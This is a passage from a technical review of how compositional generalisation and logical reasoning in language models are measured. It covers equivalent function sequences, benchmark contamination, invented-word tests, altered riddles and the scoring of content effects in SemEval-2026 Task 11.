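Adding a seventh function that does nothing brought the direct models' scores close to 100%. This idle function can go in seven places in a sequence of six mappings, and all seven versions give the same result. If some versions are in the training set, a model can apply what it learned from them to the rest. But the models needed at least four or five of the seven in training, which suggests they had not learned that the idle function could go anywhere.

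These scores of zero come from only six functions. Direct models might do better with a larger and more varied set, given Redhardt and colleagues' results with broader training data.

### How much sharing a test contains

A second, more varied set of functions includes sort, mode and filter. The other three functions in the set shift each letter one place along the alphabet, join two strings, and list the distinct letters in two strings. These functions produce many equivalences by themselves. Pruthi and colleagues moved sequences between training and test to vary the degree of sharing, while keeping the test set the same size.

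| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Direct model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task, showed the same effect. But the network can still fail on a test sequence that has an equivalent in the training data. If it got 78% of such sequences right and all others wrong, it would score about 39% when half the test sequences had an equivalent in training, rather than the 10% it scored. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some groups of equivalent sequences have only four to six members, which leaves few for training, and that some equivalences hold for only some strings.

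Partial equivalences also make it hard to say when a test is free of sharing. The researchers linked any two sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of strings, and kept each group of linked sequences entirely in training or entirely in the test set. They then repeated the experiment with higher thresholds. At a threshold of 95%, two sequences that match on 90% of strings count as different, so one can be in training and the other in a test set that supposedly has no sharing.

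| Match needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no sharing | Accuracy with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The paper's text gives slightly different accuracies with no sharing, 1% at the lowest threshold and 85% at the highest. With either set of figures, a benchmark designer who removed only near-exact equivalents could report that a direct model generalises well even though it has mostly learned to reuse familiar results.

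The 1% threshold may group sequences too broadly. Sequences that agree on only one string in a hundred behave very differently, and linking them in chains produces just 14 groups. The sequences in a group also tend to end with the same functions, so moving a whole group into the test can remove an ending from training. The network then faces an unfamiliar order of functions as well as an unfamiliar result, which could account for some of the drop. The random mappings provide cleaner evidence because the researchers split those sequences at random and direct models still scored zero.

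### Where each function appears

Unfamiliar order is the second factor that Pruthi and colleagues measured. Module coverage is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same functions, in training and in the test. To measure how far coverage shifts, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of training sequences with function i in a given position, and qᵢ is its share in the test. The position-wise shift is the average of D over all positions. The pair-wise shift applies the same formula to adjacent pairs of functions.

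For example, suppose every sequence starts with either sort or shift, and each starts half of the training sequences. If sort starts 90% of the test sequences, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the same test set, D would be about 1.76 if sort started 10% of the training sequences, and infinite if it started none. The compound divergence used for CFQ, by contrast, cannot exceed 1.

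Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise shift grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. Writing out the intermediate results therefore doesn't prevent this loss when a model has rarely or never applied a function at a given position. This resembles context-tying, with positions as the contexts. Models that encode the distance between items did better than models that encode absolute positions, particularly with the random mappings. Missing pairs mattered less with those mappings, where accuracy fell little unless the test used pairs entirely absent from training.

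Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models did well on new sequences of the length they had trained on but much worse on sequences of very different lengths. The researchers padded shorter sequences with the idle function, so changing the length also changed which functions appeared in which positions.

Skewing the sample towards certain positions also reduced the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 in the most extreme case. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained comparison models on equally few sequences but with no shift in coverage. Having fewer sequences explained part of the effect on the varied functions, but a significant part remained. On the random mappings, it made almost no difference.

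Equivalences also made the step-by-step results harder to interpret. On the varied functions, these models sometimes reached the right answer despite wrong intermediate results, so their final answers were more accurate than their working. With the random mappings, the two were equally accurate. A test of step-by-step reasoning should therefore mark every step, because a correct final answer may come from a shortcut.

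### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

To check whether equivalence matters outside artificial tasks, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, where one task is to predict a program's output. For each problem, LiveCodeBench collects several solutions from coding websites, all doing the same thing in different ways.

The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 examples. Different versions of the training data included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems. They tested the model on held-out solutions. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problems, but only minimally otherwise. The pattern persisted when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs.

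Performance on a few problems improved even without any shared solutions, perhaps because similar functions had different names elsewhere in the training data. The researchers also could not control the length, order or structure of real programs, some of which used quite different libraries. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also note that their main results concern simple sequences and may not extend to nested or branching structures.

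They also assume that Llama had not learned to predict program outputs in pretraining, and cite its score before fine-tuning as evidence. But the solutions came from public websites, and that score can't show whether Llama had already read some of them.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new, not just its sequence of parts. This seems right for models that answer directly, but less clearly so for models that work step by step, because a model that writes every intermediate result correctly has shown how it combined the parts even if the final result is familiar.

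### Words the model has already met

Pretraining creates a different problem for older benchmarks, known as uncontrolled lexical exposure. COGS withholds "hedgehog" from object position in its training data, and SCAN withholds "jump" from longer commands. These combinations are new to a network trained only on the benchmark, but a pretrained model has almost certainly read sentences like "she saw a hedgehog".

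Psychologists avoid the problem by using invented words. In Jean Berko's test from 1958, children see a picture of a "wug" and have to say what two of them are called. A child who says "wugs" must have formed the plural rather than remembered it, as they might with "slugs".

Kim and Linzen applied the same idea to COGS with Paul Smolensky in 2022. They fine-tuned T5, a model pretrained on about a trillion words and word fragments, after replacing each controlled word in two different ways:

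| Form of the controlled words | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words, such as "hedgehog" | 83% |
| Made-up strings, such as "bahufowu" | 64% to 69% |
| New vocabulary items with random starting values | 32% |
| New vocabulary items that start from the average of existing ones | 6% |

The drop was smaller with made-up strings (14 to 19 percentage points) than with new vocabulary items (51 points or more), because the model reads a made-up string as several familiar fragments, while a new vocabulary item is a single unit that it has never processed.

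Not all of this drop is a failure to recombine words. The researchers also tested the new words in new sentences where they kept their familiar role. With made-up strings, accuracy was 70% to 78% in familiar roles and 74% to 80% in new ones, so the model seems to have had trouble with the strings themselves. With randomly initialised vocabulary items, it scored 79% in familiar roles but 37% in new ones, which is much better evidence of a failure to generalise.

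Pretraining could even lower scores. With randomly initialised vocabulary items, a small version of T5 scored 28% after full pretraining but 75% without any. If a learner has a rule over variables, the way a new noun is represented should not affect its performance, as long as it recognises the word as a noun.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the experiment to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" split. Pretrained models' accuracy again fell sharply when made-up strings replaced ordinary words, while networks trained from scratch did about as well with either. This confirms that familiar words help pretrained models, but not whether the models had learned the withheld uses during pretraining or just found the words easier to process, because every word is equally new to a network trained from scratch.

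Exposure to a word also doesn't ensure success. T5 scored 95.0% on SCAN's "jump" split, but BART, another pretrained model, scored 0.4%. On COGS, T5 scored 82.9% and BART scored 78.6%.

### Whether different benchmarks agree

Results like T5's and BART's led Sun and colleagues to ask whether compositional benchmarks measure the same ability. They ranked six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets and scored how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning no relationship. The average agreement between two splits was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gave an agreement of 0.76.

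Results correlated slightly more between two splits of one dataset (0.38) than between two datasets split by the same method (0.32), so the choice of data mattered at least as much as the definition of compositionality. Each correlation is imprecise because only six types of model were tested, but the low average makes it risky to call one model more compositional than another based on a single benchmark.

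Low scores can mislead as well as high ones. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue that semantically irrelevant details of the logical notation in COGS affect how well models do, so a network could understand a sentence in the relevant sense and still lose marks over the notation. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS task with one on which models fail completely, and argue that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks. If a training set does not determine which generalisation is correct, we can infer little about the learner from a score of zero.

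### Test questions in disguise

A model may also have trained on the test questions themselves, or on close equivalents. This contamination is easiest to study when the developer publishes the training data, as Olmo 3's developers have. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples worded differently from a test question but from which a model can learn enough to answer it. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written program that does so. Semantic duplication is close to composition equivalence, although a semantic duplicate can also pose a more general problem than the test question.

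The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to find similar pairs, then had a language model judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and for 76% of questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Standard filters removed few of these duplicates because most look for shared text. No single filter removed more than about 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

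Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary data, with or without duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Each duplicated question had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than the others on the half of MuSR that had no duplicates. Holding out questions from a benchmark is not enough if the model has trained on similar ones.

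The researchers call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly did not carry over to a related benchmark. That evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related benchmark, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. Training on duplicates of MBPP questions raised scores on a different set of programming problems from 55.3% to 67.0%, so such training can also teach something more general.

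They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error. Outsiders could find it only because the data were public, and they can't run the same check on most leading models.

### Measuring how far a test is from training

When the training data are known, researchers can grade how new each combination is. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) does this for images with labelled attributes, such as size, shape and colour. Its similarity index, c, is the smallest number of relevant attributes that a test image may share with the closest training image.

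If the test image is a small blue cube and c is 2, the training set can include small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes. A network that has learned "small cube" as a single unit can still recognise the size and shape. If c is 1, the training set contains small things, blue things and cubes, but no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue things. The network then has to recognise each attribute separately. If c is 0, even an individual attribute value may be new.

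An older method withholds one pair of attributes at a time and needs a new training run for each pair. Camposampiero and colleagues withhold all the chosen combinations at once, so each model needs only one run. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. Nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalised properly when c was 0. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with c in most cases. At c = 1, accuracy was 11.6% lower on average than with the older method, partly because the new method withholds about 40% of the images instead of 10%.

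The results show that claims about generalisation depend heavily on the split. On some datasets, most models were almost perfect when test images could differ from training images in only one attribute, but struggled at c = 1. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did worse than models trained from scratch, so pretraining does not always help in vision either.

Nobody can calculate c for a model with unknown training data, because the closest training example is unknown. Researchers can still calculate it for the examples they use in fine-tuning or put in a prompt. The result would show how well the model extends those examples, but not whether it had already learned the missing combinations. The method also needs a complete list of relevant attributes, which is much harder to write for ordinary sentences than for coloured shapes.

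### Asking for rules when the data are unknown

Xu and colleagues' program-writing test doesn't hold out any combinations, so it doesn't matter whether some combinations appeared in the model's pretraining data.

Rule-writing has its own confounds, most obviously programming skill. To test for this one, Xu and colleagues described the rules in words and asked four models to turn them into programs. The models succeeded at least 98% of the time, so programming was not the obstacle in this simple task, though it might be in a harder one. Scoring also depends on a hand-written procedure for extracting the rules from each program, and this procedure may not work for programs written in unfamiliar ways.

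Pretraining can still affect which rules a model finds. In the easiest version of the task, the first letter controls the first row of the grid, the second letter the second row, and so on. When Xu and colleagues shuffled which letter controlled which row, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5, o3-mini's from 95.7 to 73.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 84.7 to 79.0. The shuffled rules are no more complex, but they break a pattern that is very common in ordinary data.

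A model can also write good rules but answer badly, or the reverse. When Xu and colleagues gave models 8 of the 16 examples and asked for outputs on new inputs, accuracy did not correlate significantly with the rule-writing scores. Qwen-Max got every answer right in the easiest version, although its rule-writing score was only 46.7. A closed model that writes a correct and compact program can therefore find and state the rule, but it may not use that rule when it answers directly. A closed model that writes a poor program may still have a rule.

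Testers can also use fresh random mappings, like those of Pruthi and colleagues, on closed models. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to map 26 letters one-to-one onto themselves, so a newly drawn mapping is almost certainly absent from any training set. A tester could put two mappings in the prompt and ask for their combined effect, once directly and once with the intermediate result. Success would show that the model can combine rules given in the prompt, whatever its training data contained, but not how it learned to do this or whether it could do the same with words whose meanings it learned in training.

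## Varying content to separate a rule from a heuristic

Random letter mappings have no familiar content that could bias a model's answers. A model that combines two of them correctly might still reject a valid argument about cigarettes because the conclusion is implausible. To test for this, researchers change a problem's content while keeping its form, or change the right answer while keeping the problem's familiar appearance. Unlike a held-out split, these tests work even when outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

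### One argument in nine versions

Take the argument "Whales are bigger than dogs. Dogs are bigger than ants. So whales are bigger than ants." The table shows how three imaginary answerers would judge it and eight variants:

- The rule-follower works out whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are.
- The overlap answerer calls an argument valid if every word of the conclusion appears in the premises.
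- The belief answerer calls an argument valid if the conclusion, read in the ordinary way, is true.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion | Rule | Overlap | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Whales are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than ants | Whales are bigger than ants | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Valid, unbelievable | Ants are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than whales | Ants are bigger than whales | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
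| Invalid, believable | Ants are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than whales | Whales are bigger than ants | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Whales are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than ants | Ants are bigger than whales | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Reworded | Whales are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than ants | Ants are smaller than whales | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
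| Invented words, valid | Feps are bigger than daxes; daxes are bigger than wugs | Feps are bigger than wugs | Valid | Valid | Guess |
| Invented words, invalid | Feps are bigger than daxes; daxes are bigger than wugs | Wugs are bigger than feps | Invalid | Valid | Guess |
| Altered convention: "bigger" means exactly one size bigger | Whales are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than ants | Whales are bigger than ants | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
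| Altered puzzle | Whales are bigger than dogs; whales are bigger than ants | Dogs are bigger than ants | Invalid | Valid | Valid |

All three answerers accept the original argument, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The first four versions cover every combination of validity and believability. The overlap and belief answerers each get two of these right, so an overall score of 50% would not show which heuristic was used. A tester therefore has to report results for the four types separately.

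On those four versions, the overlap answerer also gives the same answers as someone who calls every argument valid. The reworded version distinguishes the two because "smaller" does not appear in the premises. Ordinary syllogisms rarely allow this check because their conclusions normally reuse the words of the premises. As with the word-order pairs that InferSent failed on, a small change of wording reveals a difference that more examples of the same kind could not.

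### Invented words

Invented words rule out answers from memory, as in the "wug" test. They also remove beliefs about the conclusion, which provides a baseline for measuring the effect of belief. Suppose a model accepts 95% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60% of those with unbelievable ones. If it accepts 80% of those with invented words, believable conclusions seem to raise acceptance and unbelievable ones seem to lower it. If it accepts 95%, only unbelievable conclusions seem to have an effect.

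The baseline can underestimate or overestimate how well a model has learned the rule. Pretrained models have trouble reading made-up strings, as the COGS experiments with "bahufowu" showed, so a low score may reflect that trouble rather than a failure to learn the rule. In the biased-exposure experiment, InferSent did well on phrases it had never seen but failed on phrases it had seen in the wrong context. A model that passes with made-up words like "fep" and "wug" could therefore still fail with familiar words like "whale" and "ant".

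### Altered conventions

An altered convention keeps the familiar symbols but changes what they mean, so that a remembered result is wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to 11 tasks. The clearest is addition in base 9, which has no digit for nine and writes that number as 10. To add 27 and 62:

1. Seven plus two is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is again nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
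3. The answer is 100.

The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in base 9 and base 10, but a model's training data contains far more sums in base 10. GPT-4 was close to perfect on two-digit sums in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9.

A model might instead get the sums wrong because it doesn't understand what base 9 is. The study therefore includes comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes next in the new base. A model that passes the check but gets the sums wrong understands the convention but can't calculate reliably with it.

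A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was only reciting, since most people would also make more mistakes in base 9. Wu, Qiu and colleagues suggest that people would do worse under time pressure but could succeed with enough time, though they did not test this. The wrong answers would be better evidence of reciting than the drop itself. A model that answers 89 has given the base-10 result, whereas one that answers 90 has probably tried to carry in base 9 and made a mistake. The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test design is still useful.

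### Altered puzzles

An altered puzzle keeps the same conventions but changes the text slightly so that the well-known answer is wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

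The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: used a trick or unusual reading | 82.7% | 49.7% |
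| People: used a trick or unusual reading | 63.3% | 11.6% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Models and people had about the same average score across both kinds of question (68% and 66%), so a test that mixed the two would not have shown the difference.

The best evidence that memory was responsible comes from a separate test. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving it (odds ratio 1.43) but lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76). General ability can't easily explain this, because it should help with both versions.

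However, the models looked for a trick much less often when there was none, so they were not responding to appearance alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually changed its approach correctly. A few of the altered questions are still riddles. "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" has no obvious literal answer, so a model that looks for a clever one is not clearly making a mistake. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting any answer that logically resolved the question, and the table uses those more generous marks.

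### How SemEval-2026 scored content effects

The largest recent use of the crossed design is Task 11 of SemEval 2026, on content effects in syllogisms. SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same task. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

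The training set has 960 English syllogisms, split almost equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. The English test set has 191, or about 48 of each type. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises or used 12 languages.

As Kartáč and colleagues set it out, the content effect (CE) is the average of four gaps in accuracy:

CE = ¼ (|A_vp − A_vu| + |A_ip − A_iu| + |A_vp − A_ip| + |A_vu − A_iu|)

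Here A is the percentage of correct answers, v and i stand for valid and invalid, and p and u for plausible and implausible. The first two gaps measure the effect of plausibility. The other two measure whether the system favours one answer, whatever the content. The competition then combined CE with overall accuracy:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect (CE) is in percentage points, so a system with 95% accuracy and a CE of 5 scores 95 / (1 + ln 6), or about 34. If CE were a fraction, 0.05, the same system would score about 91. Published results confirm that CE is in percentage points, since the entry by Kartáč and colleagues had an accuracy of 95.29%, a CE of 3.21 and an official score of 39.08.

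Here is how several kinds of system would score:

| System | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Makes errors equally often on all four types | 90% | 0 | 90 |
| Makes fewer errors, but unevenly | 95% | 5 | 34 |
| Tosses a coin, on an endless test | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Calls everything valid | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Answers purely from belief | 50% | 100 | 9 |

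Uneven errors should be penalised, because a system can reach high accuracy while failing badly on the items where logic and belief conflict. But it is hard to defend a formula that ranks random guessing above a system that is right 95% of the time. The penalty also grows fastest when the content effect is small, which is where it should grow most slowly. At 95% accuracy, raising the content effect from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 39 points, while raising it from 5 to 10 lowers the score by only 6.

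Chance alone can produce small content effects. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that a 98% accurate system with no bias would show a content effect of about 2.3 on this test, enough by itself to more than halve its score. Guessing by coin toss would show an effect of about 8 and score about 16. They found that only four submissions to the main English task had a content effect significantly larger than chance would explain.

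On the leaderboard, one entry made four errors and scored 95.81 because the errors were spread almost evenly over the four types. Two other entries made one error each and scored 57.68. A single error can only fall in one type, so it always looks like a content effect. Even on a test of 1,000 items, one error would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

As in the steering experiments, a large content effect does not necessarily mean belief bias. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested a system in which language models translate each argument into logical notation and a solver checks it. The system got 98% of invalid arguments right but only 52% of valid ones. Plausibility changed accuracy by less than 4 points for both valid and invalid arguments, yet the content effect was 26.28. It would be more useful to report accuracy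 for each combination of validity and plausibility, with margins of error, than the combined score. It would also be more useful to report, as psychologists do, separate measures of how well a system distinguishes valid from invalid arguments and how willing it is to call an argument valid.

### Systems that pass the logic to a program

At least nine of the 35 entries in the main English task scored 100. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, in which Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument with letters in place of the terms, as in "All B are A". An ordinary program then identifies the argument's form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that used such a list and scored 100. The table compares some of the systems on the English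 test.

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and list (Muhamad and colleagues) | List of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone (Muhamad and colleagues) | Language model | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Qwen3 4B and theorem prover (Kartáč and colleagues) | Theorem prover | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

When a system uses a language model to identify an argument's form and then checks that form against a list of valid ones, the argument's content can't affect the check. A perfect score from such a system shows that the model can recognise the form of an argument in varied English, but not that it has learned to ignore content. Recognising form is useful, but SemEval's stated aim was to investigate how language models themselves can acquire content-independent reasoning.

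The list of forms corrected only a few of Gemini's errors, although the rows for Gemini make the difference look enormous. Gemini's content effect when working alone was 2.13, about what chance would produce at that accuracy, so there is little sign of belief bias for the list to remove.

Separating translation from evaluation made a real difference with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. Kartáč and colleagues had it translate each sentence into logic and passed the results to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. This method was 95.8% accurate on 500 training examples. Accuracy was 84.2% when Qwen judged the original English directly, and 79.2% when it judged its own translations in place of the prover. The model was therefore better at translating arguments than at evaluating them. The translations kept meaningful names such as "animal", so the content was still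 visible to Qwen when it judged them.

Content can still cause errors in the translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo's best system took a vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and used the solver only when the vote was 3 to 2. The solver overturned 30 majority verdicts, 19 of them correctly. In the other 11 cases, it rejected a valid argument because a language model had mistranslated it. Eight of those 11 arguments had unbelievable content. One began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, but the model missed the double negative. Eleven cases are too few to tell whether unbelievable content or awkward wording caused the mistranslations.

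In some entries, the model did the logical reasoning itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on arguments in which placeholders replaced the real terms. It reached 96.34% accuracy. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a best score of 27.80 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation. These results are more informative about what a network has learned than the perfect scores are.

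The answer key is another source of uncertainty. Muhamad and colleagues give one of Gemini's errors as an example of belief bias: no bikes are cars, all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. The answer key lists this argument as invalid. But the task follows Aristotle in assuming that the things named exist, and if bikes exist and are all vehicles, some vehicles must be bikes, so Gemini's answer was logically correct. Kartáč and colleagues found a similar item about birds, and explain that it doesn't count as a valid syllogism because birds are mentioned in both premises and in the conclusion. They attribute six of their own system's ten errors on the test to ambiguities of this general kind.

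### Comparing models fairly with people

A wrong answer can come from lacking an ability or from failing to use it on a particular occasion. Linguists call the ability competence and its use performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this distinction when they blamed limited memory for people's trouble with deeply nested sentences.

Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argues that researchers should give machines the benefit of the doubt when their answers differ from people's, because the difference may come from a superficial limit on either one, such as the resolution of the human eye or the set of labels a machine may choose from. He recommends placing similar limits on both, or adapting the task to each, before concluding that they differ in competence.

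A fair comparison between people and models matches their instructions and practice. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a finding that people handled nested sentences more reliably than models did. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When large models were given a prompt with much less material than the human training, the models did better than the people. A reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may initially have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

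The form of a question can affect a model's score as much as practice. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is acceptable, or check whether the model gives it a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the difference was largest for smaller models and those with less training.

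The riddle study has several such mismatches between how people and models were tested. Each person answered six questions in one sitting, half of them without a trick, and so could learn not to expect one, while the models received each question separately. People had unlimited time, whereas none of the models used extended reasoning. The researchers also discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised, which inflates the models' advantage on the genuine riddles. A fairer test would put six mixed questions in one prompt and let the model reason before answering. This might well shrink the gap on altered riddles, but nobody has reported trying it.

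### Can such allowances excuse any failure?

A sceptic can object that this reasoning makes competence impossible to disprove. If a model fails, its defenders can blame the prompt, and if it fails again with a better one, they can blame that too. Psychologists have defended human competence in the same way for decades.

Researchers can test whether an allowance for errors is justified. If asking the questions in isolation caused the models' errors on altered riddles, presenting the questions together should reduce those errors. If it doesn't, anyone defending the models needs a different explanation, with evidence for it. The same allowances must also apply to models and people, so a researcher who gives a model worked examples should test whether the same examples help people.

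Crossed designs rule out more alternative explanations. An unfamiliar format or a confusing prompt affects believable and unbelievable conclusions alike, so it can't explain why a model goes wrong mainly when logic and belief conflict. A misunderstanding that matters only on those items, such as taking "valid" to mean "true", could still explain this pattern. Evans and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1983 by repeating their instructions more strictly, and the bias remained.

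Making a test easier may also let a model pass without using the rule. Solved examples from HANS can teach a model that shared words don't guarantee entailment, and a choice between two answers can let it pick the more plausible one. An easier test therefore needs its own items on which the rule and the heuristic give different answers. If a model does well on those items, with no hint in the prompt about which heuristic to avoid, its earlier failure was probably one of performance rather than competence.
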